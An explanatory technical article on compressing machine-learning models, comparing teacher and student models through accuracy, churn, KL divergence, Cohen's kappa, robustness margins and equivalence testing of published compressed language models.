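# Does equal accuracy mean equal behaviour? Compressed student models and their teachers

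## Teachers, students and the difference between accuracy and fidelity

Model compression turns a trained machine-learning model into one that needs less memory, computation or energy to run. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the compressed one the student. The terms come from knowledge distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, and they fit other kinds of compression only loosely.

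Developers usually accept a student as a substitute for its teacher when the two score about the same on held-out test examples. But the score only counts correct answers. Two models with the same score can get different questions right, or give the same answers with very different confidence, so a student that matches its teacher's score may still behave differently.

### Why developers compress models, and how

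Memory is often the tightest constraint, because the hardware has to hold all of a language model's billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while the model runs. Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, estimate that a model with 7 billion weights needs about 13 GB when each weight takes 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), compression shrinks the largest model from 64.0 to 19.2 GB. Speed is the other motive for compression. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QATFactory*, point out that the peak throughput of Nvidia's B200 chip is four times as high in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a company that serves models at high precision leaves much of its hardware's capacity unused.

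All these figures come from quantisation, which keeps the network's structure but stores its weights at lower numerical precision. One common 4-bit format stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of weights. A weight of 2.4 on that scale is rounded to 2. Developers can round a finished model, or they can simulate the rounding during further training so that the weights adapt to it. Apple used the second method for its third generation of foundation models in 2026 and, as is usual, described the result as much smaller with accuracy still high.

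Pruning removes weights, or larger parts such as neurons and whole layers, that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a separate network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In practice, developers combine these methods. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes a common sequence in which developers prune a large model, then use the original as the pruned model's teacher. The QATFactory software does something similar for quantisation, using the full-precision model as the teacher of its 4-bit copy.

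Close agreement between a quantised model and its original is weak evidence that a distilled student will agree closely with its teacher. A quantised model starts as a slightly altered copy of the original, whereas a distilled student may have a different architecture and different starting weights, in which case only the teacher's outputs connect the two.

### Distillation step by step

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. It starts from the way a classifier produces an answer. For each possible class the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

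pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes. Language models work the same way, with tokens (words or fragments of words) as the classes. Gemma 4 chooses among about 262,000 tokens at every step.

The point of raising the temperature lies in the wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW: a good classifier will hardly ever take it for a garbage truck, yet that mistake is many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. The ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises, and a plain label ("car") omits it. At temperature 1, however, both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely influence training. Suppose that a teacher and a half-trained student produce these logits for the photograph:

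| Class | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 4 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 0.982 | 0.665 | 6 | 0.965 | 0.576 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.018 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.212 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.212 |

Both models predict correctly with near certainty. Their outputs at temperature 4 clearly show that the student has not yet learned that a car resembles a truck more than it does a carrot.

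Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is, with one term for the true label and one for the teacher:

L = α · H(y, q₁) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p_T, q_T)

In this formula, y is the true label, written as probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest; p_T and q_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T; and q₁ is the student's distribution at temperature 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln bⱼ, which is large when b gives little probability to classes that are likely under a. The weight α sets the balance between the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when the true labels had much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

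The label term always uses temperature 1, so it is −ln 0.965 = 0.036 in both cases. At T = 1 the teacher term is 0.109, and with α = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 0.036 + 0.9 × 0.109 = 0.102. At T = 4 the cross-entropy is 0.886, the factor T² multiplies it by 16, and the loss is 12.76. Most of the loss at T = 4 is a constant that comes from the spread of the teacher's own distribution, which no change in the student can reduce. Without the constant, the teacher term is 0.016 at T = 1 and 0.86 at T = 4.

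The student learns from the slope of the loss with respect to each of its logits. For the teacher term, which is multiplied by T², that slope is T · (q_T − p_T). On the truck logit it is about −0.0003 at temperature 1, which has almost no effect, and −0.13 at temperature 4, which clearly pushes the logit upwards. Without the factor T², the slopes would shrink roughly with 1/T², so any change of temperature would upset the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures, the teacher term amounts to matching the teacher's logits. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

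*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) still combines two loss terms in this way, with a language model of 7 billion weights as teacher. "Distillation" can also refer more loosely to training a student only on text the teacher has written. Such a student trains on the teacher's chosen words but not on the probabilities behind them.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained without the large network's outputs made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match those outputs at temperature 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers had raised its bias towards that class by an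 amount they tuned on the same test set. Whatever the student learned about 3s came from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

This is good evidence that the student learns something from the teacher beyond the labels. But 74 and 67 are error counts, which don't show whether the two networks misclassified the same images.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of test items on which a model's most probable answer matches the label. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right, so a student that copies its teacher's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two and reports that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to do so.

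The simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer. The disagreement rate is the remainder. Five images are enough to separate agreement from accuracy:

| Image | Correct label | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Car | Car |
| 2 | Truck | Truck | Truck |
| 3 | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot |
| 4 | Car | Car | Truck |
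| 5 | Truck | Carrot | Truck |

Each model gets four of the five right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. They agree on three, so top-1 agreement is 60 per cent.

Agreement ignores confidence. The usual measure that includes it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Testers average it over all inputs or, for language models, over all token positions, with both models reading the same preceding text. If the teacher gives the three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on a second input, and the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.05 × ln(1/6) + 0.05 × ln 0.5, or about 0.24. For the photograph of the BMW it was 0.016 at temperature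 1, so the mean over the two inputs is 0.13. The teacher and student still rank the same class first on both inputs, so their top-1 agreement is 100 per cent.

Swapping the teacher and student distributions changes the result, from 0.24 to 0.36 in the second example. The teacher usually comes first for this purpose, and that order penalises a student most for giving low probability to answers that have high probability under the teacher.

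A small enough KL divergence does guarantee the same top answer. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a proof that if the teacher's top answer leads its second by a probability margin m, the student must have the same top answer whenever the divergence is below m²/2. In the example, the margin is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.36, so a divergence of 0.24 is safe. When the teacher's top two probabilities are close, say 0.50 and 0.40, the threshold falls to 0.005 and the guarantee is of little use. A given average divergence also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of changed answers. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models and found that the rate of changed top tokens per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts. KL figures are therefore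 best compared within one model and one body of text.

### Clean data and accuracy are separate choices

Discussions of compression often confuse the inputs of a test with the statistic computed on them. Clean test data are held-out examples, drawn like the training data and not altered to mislead the model. Testers can compute accuracy, agreement or KL divergence on them, and all three work equally well on altered or hostile inputs. When a clean benchmark fails to show a difference between teacher and student, the inputs may be unable to reveal it, or the testers may have computed only accuracy.

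Even when two students are about equally accurate on clean inputs, their confidence can differ. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT, an early language model from Google, and tested the results on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A distilled version scored 81.3 and 81.1 per cent on the two halves of the test. Another version, made by replacing BERT's layers step by step with more compact ones, without a distillation loss, scored 81.8 and 80.7. Their agreement with BERT was also similar, at 88.9 and 88.1 per cent. But on a measure of how closely their probabilities matched BERT's, where 100 means identical, the distilled model scored 89.0 and the other 82.5, a gap far larger than the variation over three runs. Both students were about three points less accurate than BERT, so the result does not show how a student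 as accurate as its teacher would compare with it.

The QATFactory experiments include a smaller example. Two 4-bit versions of the language model Qwen3.5 9B have the same average accuracy over eight benchmarks, 68.9 per cent, but their mean KL divergences from the original model are 0.0682 and 0.0746. That gap is modest, and the divergences were measured on texts other than the benchmark questions. The two versions also differ in accuracy on individual benchmarks, with one ahead by 4.7 points on a programming benchmark and the other ahead by 4.0 points on competition mathematics.

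### Who needs fidelity

Fidelity matters most to people who have already tested the teacher and want those tests to count for the student. In *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who validates a full-precision model on the ground and then sends up a compressed one. They argue that even a gain in accuracy is then an "unvalidated change in behavior" if the KL divergence rises with it. Fidelity also matters when a pipeline acts on confidence. If it refers every answer below 0.8 to a human, a student with a confidence of 0.6 where the teacher's was 0.9 creates more work for the human, even if its answer is the same. Felicio adds systems that reuse stored outputs, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one keeps only the tokens it accepts, so disagreement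 slows generation. Someone who wants only correct answers, and can check them on a representative test, has much less reason to care about fidelity. Low divergence may even be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared 28 quantised versions of one Qwen model and found that KL divergence had no correlation with benchmark quality among the 17 closest to the original. Among the 11 more heavily degraded versions the correlation was strong (−0.80), so a large divergence remains a useful warning of damage.

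## What equal accuracy leaves undetermined

The accuracy scores of two models on the same test determine the minimum and maximum number of answers on which they can differ. In Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images and the distilled network made 74, so their answers must have differed on at least 7 images. They can't have differed on more than 141, the sum of the two error counts, because at least one network is wrong wherever they differ. Any number from 7 to 141 is consistent with those counts.

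### Which model is right on which item

These limits follow from a table that sorts the test items by which model gets them right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, use it to compare language models with their quantised versions, but it works for any teacher and student:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | p₁₁ | p₁₀ | a |
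| Teacher wrong | p₀₁ | p₀₀ | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

Each cell is a share of the test set, and a and b are the accuracies of teacher and student. p₁₀ is the share of items the student lost, and p₀₁ is the share it gained. Their sum is the churn, the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Their difference, p₁₀ − p₀₁, equals a − b. When a developer reports that compression reduced accuracy by one point, that figure is only the net loss. The student may have lost 1 per cent of the items and gained none, or lost 10 per cent and gained 9. When the accuracies are equal, the gains and losses cancel, whatever their size.

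The share that both models get right, p₁₁, can't be larger than either accuracy. It also has a floor. Adding a and b counts the jointly correct items twice, so the share that at least one model gets right is a + b − p₁₁, and this can't exceed 1. Together these constraints give

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ p₁₁ ≤ min(a, b)

Rababah and colleagues state this as a theorem. In their example, two models each score 60 per cent, and the share of items that both get right can be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

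Similar reasoning gives the limits on the disagreement rate D. The models disagree on every item that only one of them gets right, and there are at least |a − b| of those. They agree on every item that both get right, so disagreement needs an error by at least one of them:

|a − b| ≤ D ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, or 1 if that sum is larger.

Joint correctness, the share of questions that two models both answer correctly, is easily misread as a measure of disagreement. Rababah and colleagues tested the language model Mistral 7B and a 6-bit version of it on school science questions. They report a joint correctness of 68.2 per cent and treat the remaining 31.8 per cent as the rate of flipped decisions, but that remainder includes the questions both versions got wrong. The original scored 80.8 per cent and the quantised version 71.0 per cent. Only the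 original was right on 12.6 per cent of the questions, and only the quantised version was right on 2.8 per cent, a churn of 15.4 per cent. The disagreement rate would reach 31.8 per cent only if the two versions had chosen different wrong answers on every question that both got wrong.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a teacher and student both score 90 per cent on a test of 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. Each model makes 100 errors. If these fall on the same items, the models give identical answers on the whole test. If they never fall on the same item, the models differ on 200 items. If the errors are independent, the teacher's result on an item does not help predict the student's. The student then gets 90 of the teacher's 100 errors right and misses 90 of the 900 items the teacher got right, so the models differ on 180. The table repeats the calculation for two models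 that both score 60 per cent.

| How the errors fall | Both right, at 90% | Answers differ, at 90% | Both right, at 60% | Answers differ, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same items | 900 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Independently | 810 | 180 | 360 | 480 |
| Never on the same item | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

Two models with the same score can disagree on far more items when that score is low. At 60 per cent accuracy they can differ on up to four items in five, but at 99 per cent they can differ on at most 20 of the 1,000 items. Matching scores are therefore decent evidence that the models agree on a benchmark when the scores are near 100 per cent, but very little evidence of it when the benchmark is hard.

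Even a small overall disagreement can matter if it is concentrated in one kind of input. If both models are 90 per cent accurate, the student could fail on all 100 photographs taken at night while the teacher gets them all right and makes its errors on other photographs.

When items have more than two possible answers, churn and disagreement can differ. If two models are both 90 per cent accurate and get the same 100 items wrong, their churn is zero, but they may give different wrong answers on all 100. Any two models with this accuracy still cannot disagree on more than 200 items.

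The limits also explain why high agreement alone is not evidence of copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60 per cent of items, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70 per cent. The middle model would look like the better copy of the strongest, although neither learned from it.

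### Correcting for accuracy: Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ) is a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong, in order to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. It starts from the agreement that two models with accuracies a and b would reach if their errors were independent:

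c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, p₁₁ + p₀₀. Kappa is the part of the possible excess over chance that the models achieve:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Since 1 − c_obs is the churn, kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed churn to the churn expected from independent errors. In the example, at either accuracy, κ is 1 if the two models err on the same items and 0 if their errors are independent. If their errors never coincide, κ is −0.11 at 90 per cent accuracy and −0.67 at 60 per cent. When both models have the same accuracy a, and a is at least a half, the lowest possible κ is −(1 − a)/a, so κ can reach −1 only when both score exactly 50 per cent.

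*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of items on which a student copies its teacher's result, right or wrong. This assumes that the copied items are chosen at random and that on the rest the student is right or wrong independently of the teacher, with the same accuracy. If both models are 90 per cent accurate, a kappa of 0.5 means that one is right and the other wrong on 90 of 1,000 items, half the number expected from independent errors. A kappa of 0.5 does not prove that the student copied anything, because two models trained separately may also find the same items difficult.

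Kappa becomes unreliable as errors become rare. If both models are perfect, it is undefined, and if only one is perfect, it is zero, however accurate the other is. If both score 99 per cent on 1,000 items, each makes 10 errors, and one more shared error raises kappa by 0.10, compared with 0.004 if both score 60 per cent. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. Kappa is therefore least precise on easy benchmarks, where compressed models most often match their originals, so the number of items on which the two models differ is more informative there.

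This version of kappa uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Like top-1 agreement, it also ignores confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called CAPA that corrects both faults. CAPA replaces the observed agreement with the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own distribution, and it adjusts the chance level to match.

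CAPA suits comparisons between unrelated language models, but it is a poor test of copying. If two identical models both assign a probability of 0.9 to the right option on every two-option question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.82, so CAPA is 0. KL divergence is the better choice here because a value of zero means the models' predictions are identical.

### Real models agree more than they have to

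The bounds prove that equal accuracy can hide large differences, but not that it usually does. Most measurements on uncompressed models point to far more agreement than in the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images. Independent errors would have given 62 per cent, so the average corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6.

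Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate pairs shared more of their errors. The questions may be part of the reason, since competent models that correctly answer a mislabelled question are all marked wrong for the same choice.

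The pattern also holds outside neural networks. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied simple scoring models that predict whether released prisoners in Catalonia will return to prison. They derived the lowest average agreement possible for a set of models and found that models of similar accuracy agreed substantially more than that.

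Very different systems can, however, make nearly independent errors. In two of three experiments with unusual images, Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers' errors overlapped with people's hardly more than expected by chance, even though the classifiers' errors were highly consistent with one another.

Neither extreme is a good guide to two networks of the same kind. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several networks on medical images. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, and almost all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one network on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasound. Two copies would disagree on a smaller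 share of images, because an image is counted here even if only one of the 50 copies differs from the rest.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite an approximate rule that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. The rule holds if the probabilities averaged over many such networks are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are correct. In the example, it gives about 100 differing items at 90 per cent accuracy and 400 at 60 per cent, or kappas of 0.44 and 0.17. Both counts are about half the maximum. This disagreement is a noise floor, because it appears without any compression. If a distilled student with 90 per cent accuracy differs from its teacher on 100 items in 1,000, it is probably no closer to the teacher than a second training run of the teacher would be.

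### Why clean accuracy does not fix the response to changed inputs

All the limits so far concern the test items as they stand. Accuracy on those items places almost no limit on what happens when someone alters them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

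A model's robust error is the share of items that it gets wrong either unchanged or after some change up to a set size. It is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error. Clean error is the share the model gets wrong unchanged. Boundary error is the share it gets right unchanged but that a change up to that size can push across its decision boundary, where its top two classes tie. Clean accuracy determines only the clean error, so a model with 90 per cent clean accuracy can have a robust error anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent.

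How far an item lies from the boundary depends on two quantities. The margin is the lead of the top class over its nearest rival, measured in logits. The gradient of the margin is the list of its slopes with respect to each input value, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the norm of the gradient measures its overall steepness. A small change of length d, made in the most damaging direction, lowers the margin by about d times the gradient norm. The tie comes when the margin has fallen to zero, so

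distance to the boundary ≈ margin / gradient norm

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use this estimate because computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks. Suppose now that teacher and student have the same margin on an item but different gradients:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 4 |
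| Estimated distance to the boundary | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest margin after a change of size 1 | 1 | −2 |

A change of size 1 to an input can alter the student's answer but not the teacher's. On the unaltered input, however, both models have a margin of 2. With two classes, this gives the top class a probability of 0.88 in both, so they agree and their KL divergence is zero. A finer measure of fidelity than accuracy therefore won't reveal the difference unless the inputs are changed.

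A whole test set can be like this. Suppose each input is a single number, with every item of class A at 2 and every item of class B at −2, and a positive score means A. The teacher's score is the input itself. The student's score matches it at 2 and −2 but has a slope of 4 around both points, so it reaches zero at 1.5 and −1.5. Between those points it has the opposite sign to the teacher's score, crossing zero again at 0. Both models classify every item correctly, with identical probabilities. Yet if an item moves from 2 to 1, the teacher still answers A and the student answers B. For changes of up to size 1, the teacher's robust error is zero and the student's is 100 per cent.

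The size of a change to an image depends on how it is measured. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the margin has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each one. Under the Euclidean norm, the gradient has length 1, so a margin of 2 puts the boundary at a distance of 2. If size instead means the largest change to any one pixel, the matching gradient norm is the sum of the slopes, 100, and the distance is 0.02. Both distances describe the same altered image, in which every pixel has changed by 0.02. Comparisons of teacher and student robustness therefore need to use the same measure for both.

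The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly with the input, but in real networks it curves. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the estimate significantly underestimates the true distance except for inputs already very close to the boundary. The derivation in *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the remainder that the linear estimate drops, so it shows how much curvature it would take to change the result in the example. For an input change of size 1, the linear estimate lowers the student's margin by 4. The student's answer still changes if curvature adds back less than 2. The teacher's answer stays the same if curvature lowers its margin by less than a further 1. The four-to-one ratio between the distances is much less secure than the conclusion that the student's answer changes and the teacher's does not.

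Comparing two models' confidence does not replace measuring the distance to each model's decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent if items with larger logit margins are always farther from its boundary. In such a model, low confidence identifies the most fragile items. But a teacher with a gradient norm of 1 everywhere and a student with a gradient norm of 4 everywhere would both be margin-consistent, and at equal confidence an item would be four times as far from the teacher's boundary as from the student's.

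None of this shows that students are more fragile than teachers. The gradient norms of 1 and 4 are assumed, and swapping them would make the student the less fragile model. An ordinary test set can't show which model is more fragile, because it constrains slopes only where items lie close together. If two models match at two inputs 0.1 apart, their average slopes between those inputs must be equal. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the slopes could differ along any of them. A few thousand test images leave nearly all those directions unchecked, so finding out how often students are more fragile requires testing on altered inputs, for example with adversarial attacks.

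## Item-by-item comparisons of released compressed models

Item-by-item comparisons measure how often a compressed model and its original disagree, within the limits set by their accuracy scores. Most such comparisons involve quantised language models. These start as slightly altered copies of their originals, so their rates of disagreement may not carry over to distilled students, although the methods do.

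### Answers change in both directions

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, brought this kind of comparison to compressed large language models. They call an item a "flip" if the original model gets it right and the compressed model gets it wrong, or the reverse, so their flip rate is the churn. Later authors use the same word for a changed top token or a changed choice of option, which makes the flip rates they report disagreement rates.

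Across six quantisation schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original models', but churn reached 13.6 per cent. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and kept the network's intermediate values at 16, had negligible churn. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the churn figures by 43 per cent. Pruning more weights or layers from Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta, changed its MMLU accuracy little but steadily increased churn.

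Gains nearly match losses, even though a right answer can change to any of three wrong options and a wrong answer has only one right option to move to. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to wrong answers being easier to change, because the chosen option has a smaller lead in probability over the runner-up. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, that lead averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

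Suppose the original is right on 600 of 1,000 questions. At those rates, the 4-bit version changes 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same only if 30 of those 53 wrong answers change to the right option, but choosing randomly among the other three options would give about 18. The smaller lead on wrong answers is therefore only part of the explanation. The right option must also be the runner-up fairly often, and Dutta and colleagues note that wrong answers turn right more often than chance would predict.

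Churn was lower on easy tasks, at 2 to 4 per cent on trivia questions compared with 12 to 30 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To test whether churn matters in ordinary use, the researchers also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 two-turn conversations. Models with high churn on the benchmarks got clearly worse grades. This is a correlation across quantisation schemes, but it suggests that the changes aren't confined to multiple-choice questions.

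Newer models show the same cancellation. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two models from Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. They put 31,275 questions to the larger model, which has 27 billion weights, and to a 4-bit version of it. The two gave different answers to 1,000 questions. The 4-bit version got 436 questions wrong that the original got right, got 430 right that the original got wrong, and gave a different wrong answer to the other 134. Its score was six questions lower, a drop of 0.02 percentage points.

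Nearly all the changed answers were on questions where the original model was unsure. For the smaller, 9-billion-weight model, the original's top probability was below 0.7 on 16 per cent of the questions, and at least 86 per cent of the changed answers in every quantised version were on those questions. A model that is often unsure should therefore change more answers when quantised to the same precision. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that answers half of their 8,398 questions correctly. An 8-bit copy answered 5.0 per cent of the questions differently from the original, though it scored 49.5 per cent and the original scored 49.6. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8 per cent but differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8 per cent of the questions.

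### The published record

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used item-level results published by others to pair each compressed model with its original on each task. Of the 1,707 pairs, 1,398 involve quantised versions of 2023-era models that volunteers had submitted to a public leaderboard. The other 309 involve one vendor's quantised versions of Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion weights. Singh compared only items on which both models received the same prompt.

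The median churn was 12.0 per cent and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The median of the individual pairs' ratios was 3.85, but this excludes 145 pairs in which both models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those pairs, the two models got different items right. Median churn across all 145 was 7.2 per cent. In the most extreme pair, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

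The vendor's models had a median churn of 4.8 per cent, against 13.7 per cent for the volunteers' models. Their median change in accuracy was smaller by almost the same factor, so the ratio of churn to change in accuracy was 5.2 in both groups. Singh reads this as a sign that better compression has not made accuracy a better summary of behaviour.

The ratio of churn to net change, about five here, depends on the length of the test, so it is not a constant of compression. Suppose that 12 per cent of items change and that each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. On a test of 200 items, 24 change, and the gains and losses typically differ by about 4, or 2 points of accuracy. On 2,000 items, 240 change, and the typical difference is about 12, or 0.6 points. The ratio rises from 6 to 19, although the model's behaviour is the same. Many of the tests in the collection are short, so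 balanced changes would produce a ratio of roughly five.

Two compressed versions of the same model can have scores closer to each other than to the original's. In a controlled experiment, Singh compared two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Singh repeated each comparison with five different samples. On GSM8K, the scores of the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points on average, but churn was 17.7 per cent. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample.

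### What it takes to show equivalence

Developers often support a claim of equivalence by reporting that they found no statistically significant difference, but a small test may miss a real one. Suppose that a compressed model loses 9 of 100 items and gains 5, a net loss of 4 points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large if gains and losses were equally likely. Here that probability is about 42 per cent, so the difference is far from significant. But the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 2, so the data are compatible with serious damage as well as with no change.

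An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by presuming that the models' accuracies differ by a meaningful amount until the data show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the tester sets a margin m, the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter. Otherwise, the tester could choose a margin wide enough for the model to pass. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, which must reject both the hypothesis that the compressed model is worse by m or more and the hypothesis that it is better by m or more. If each test uses the usual 5 per cent level, the model passes when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. The compressed model in the 100-item example clearly does not pass with a margin of 2 points.

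The number of items needed depends on how often the two models' results differ. Each item adds −1, 0 or +1 to the net change. When gains and losses are equally likely, the variance of that contribution is the churn d, which statisticians call the discordance. Singh therefore uses the formula

n = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β) · √d / m)²

where z₁₋α = 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent level of each test and z₁₋β = 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance of passing. For MMLU, the median discordance in the collection is 0.14. With a margin of 2 points,

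n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,164 items

With that many items, the confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus about 1.3 points, so the model passes if its score is within about 0.7 points of the original's. A 1-point margin requires four times as many items, 8,656. The 2-point margin would require 7,727 items if the two models' results were treated as independent samples, which ignores that both answered the same questions.

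The count of 2,164 items is too low for its stated purpose. If the true difference is zero, it gives an 80 per cent chance of passing each one-sided test, but only about a 60 per cent chance of passing both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80 per cent means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the calculation, which gives about 2,998 items. A nonzero true difference would raise the number further.

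Under Singh's formula, a harder benchmark does not necessarily need more items. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs only 749 because its median discordance is 0.048.

Only 4.9 per cent of the volunteers' pairs and 17.2 per cent of the vendor's could be shown to be equivalent within a margin of 2 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 26.5 per cent of the volunteers' pairs and 6.1 per cent of the vendor's. For most pairs, the published results were not enough to show either equivalence or a difference.

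Singh then examined how developers support such claims in print. The audit began with 17 claims from method papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation, of which 16 met its criteria. None of the 16 came with a margin declared in advance or with item-level outputs for the tasks in question, although three sources released outputs for other tasks. Ten described the loss only in words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result and not a tolerance.

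Yet of the eleven claims that included enough information to check their test size, ten rested on more items than Singh's formula requires for a margin of 2 points. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items against a requirement of 2,010. All eleven results depend on estimated discordance, because no source reported its own. Requiring an 80 per cent chance of passing both tests would raise the number of items needed by 39 per cent, and more of the claims might then fall short. The main failing is that outsiders can't check the claims item by item. Singh does not call any of them false.

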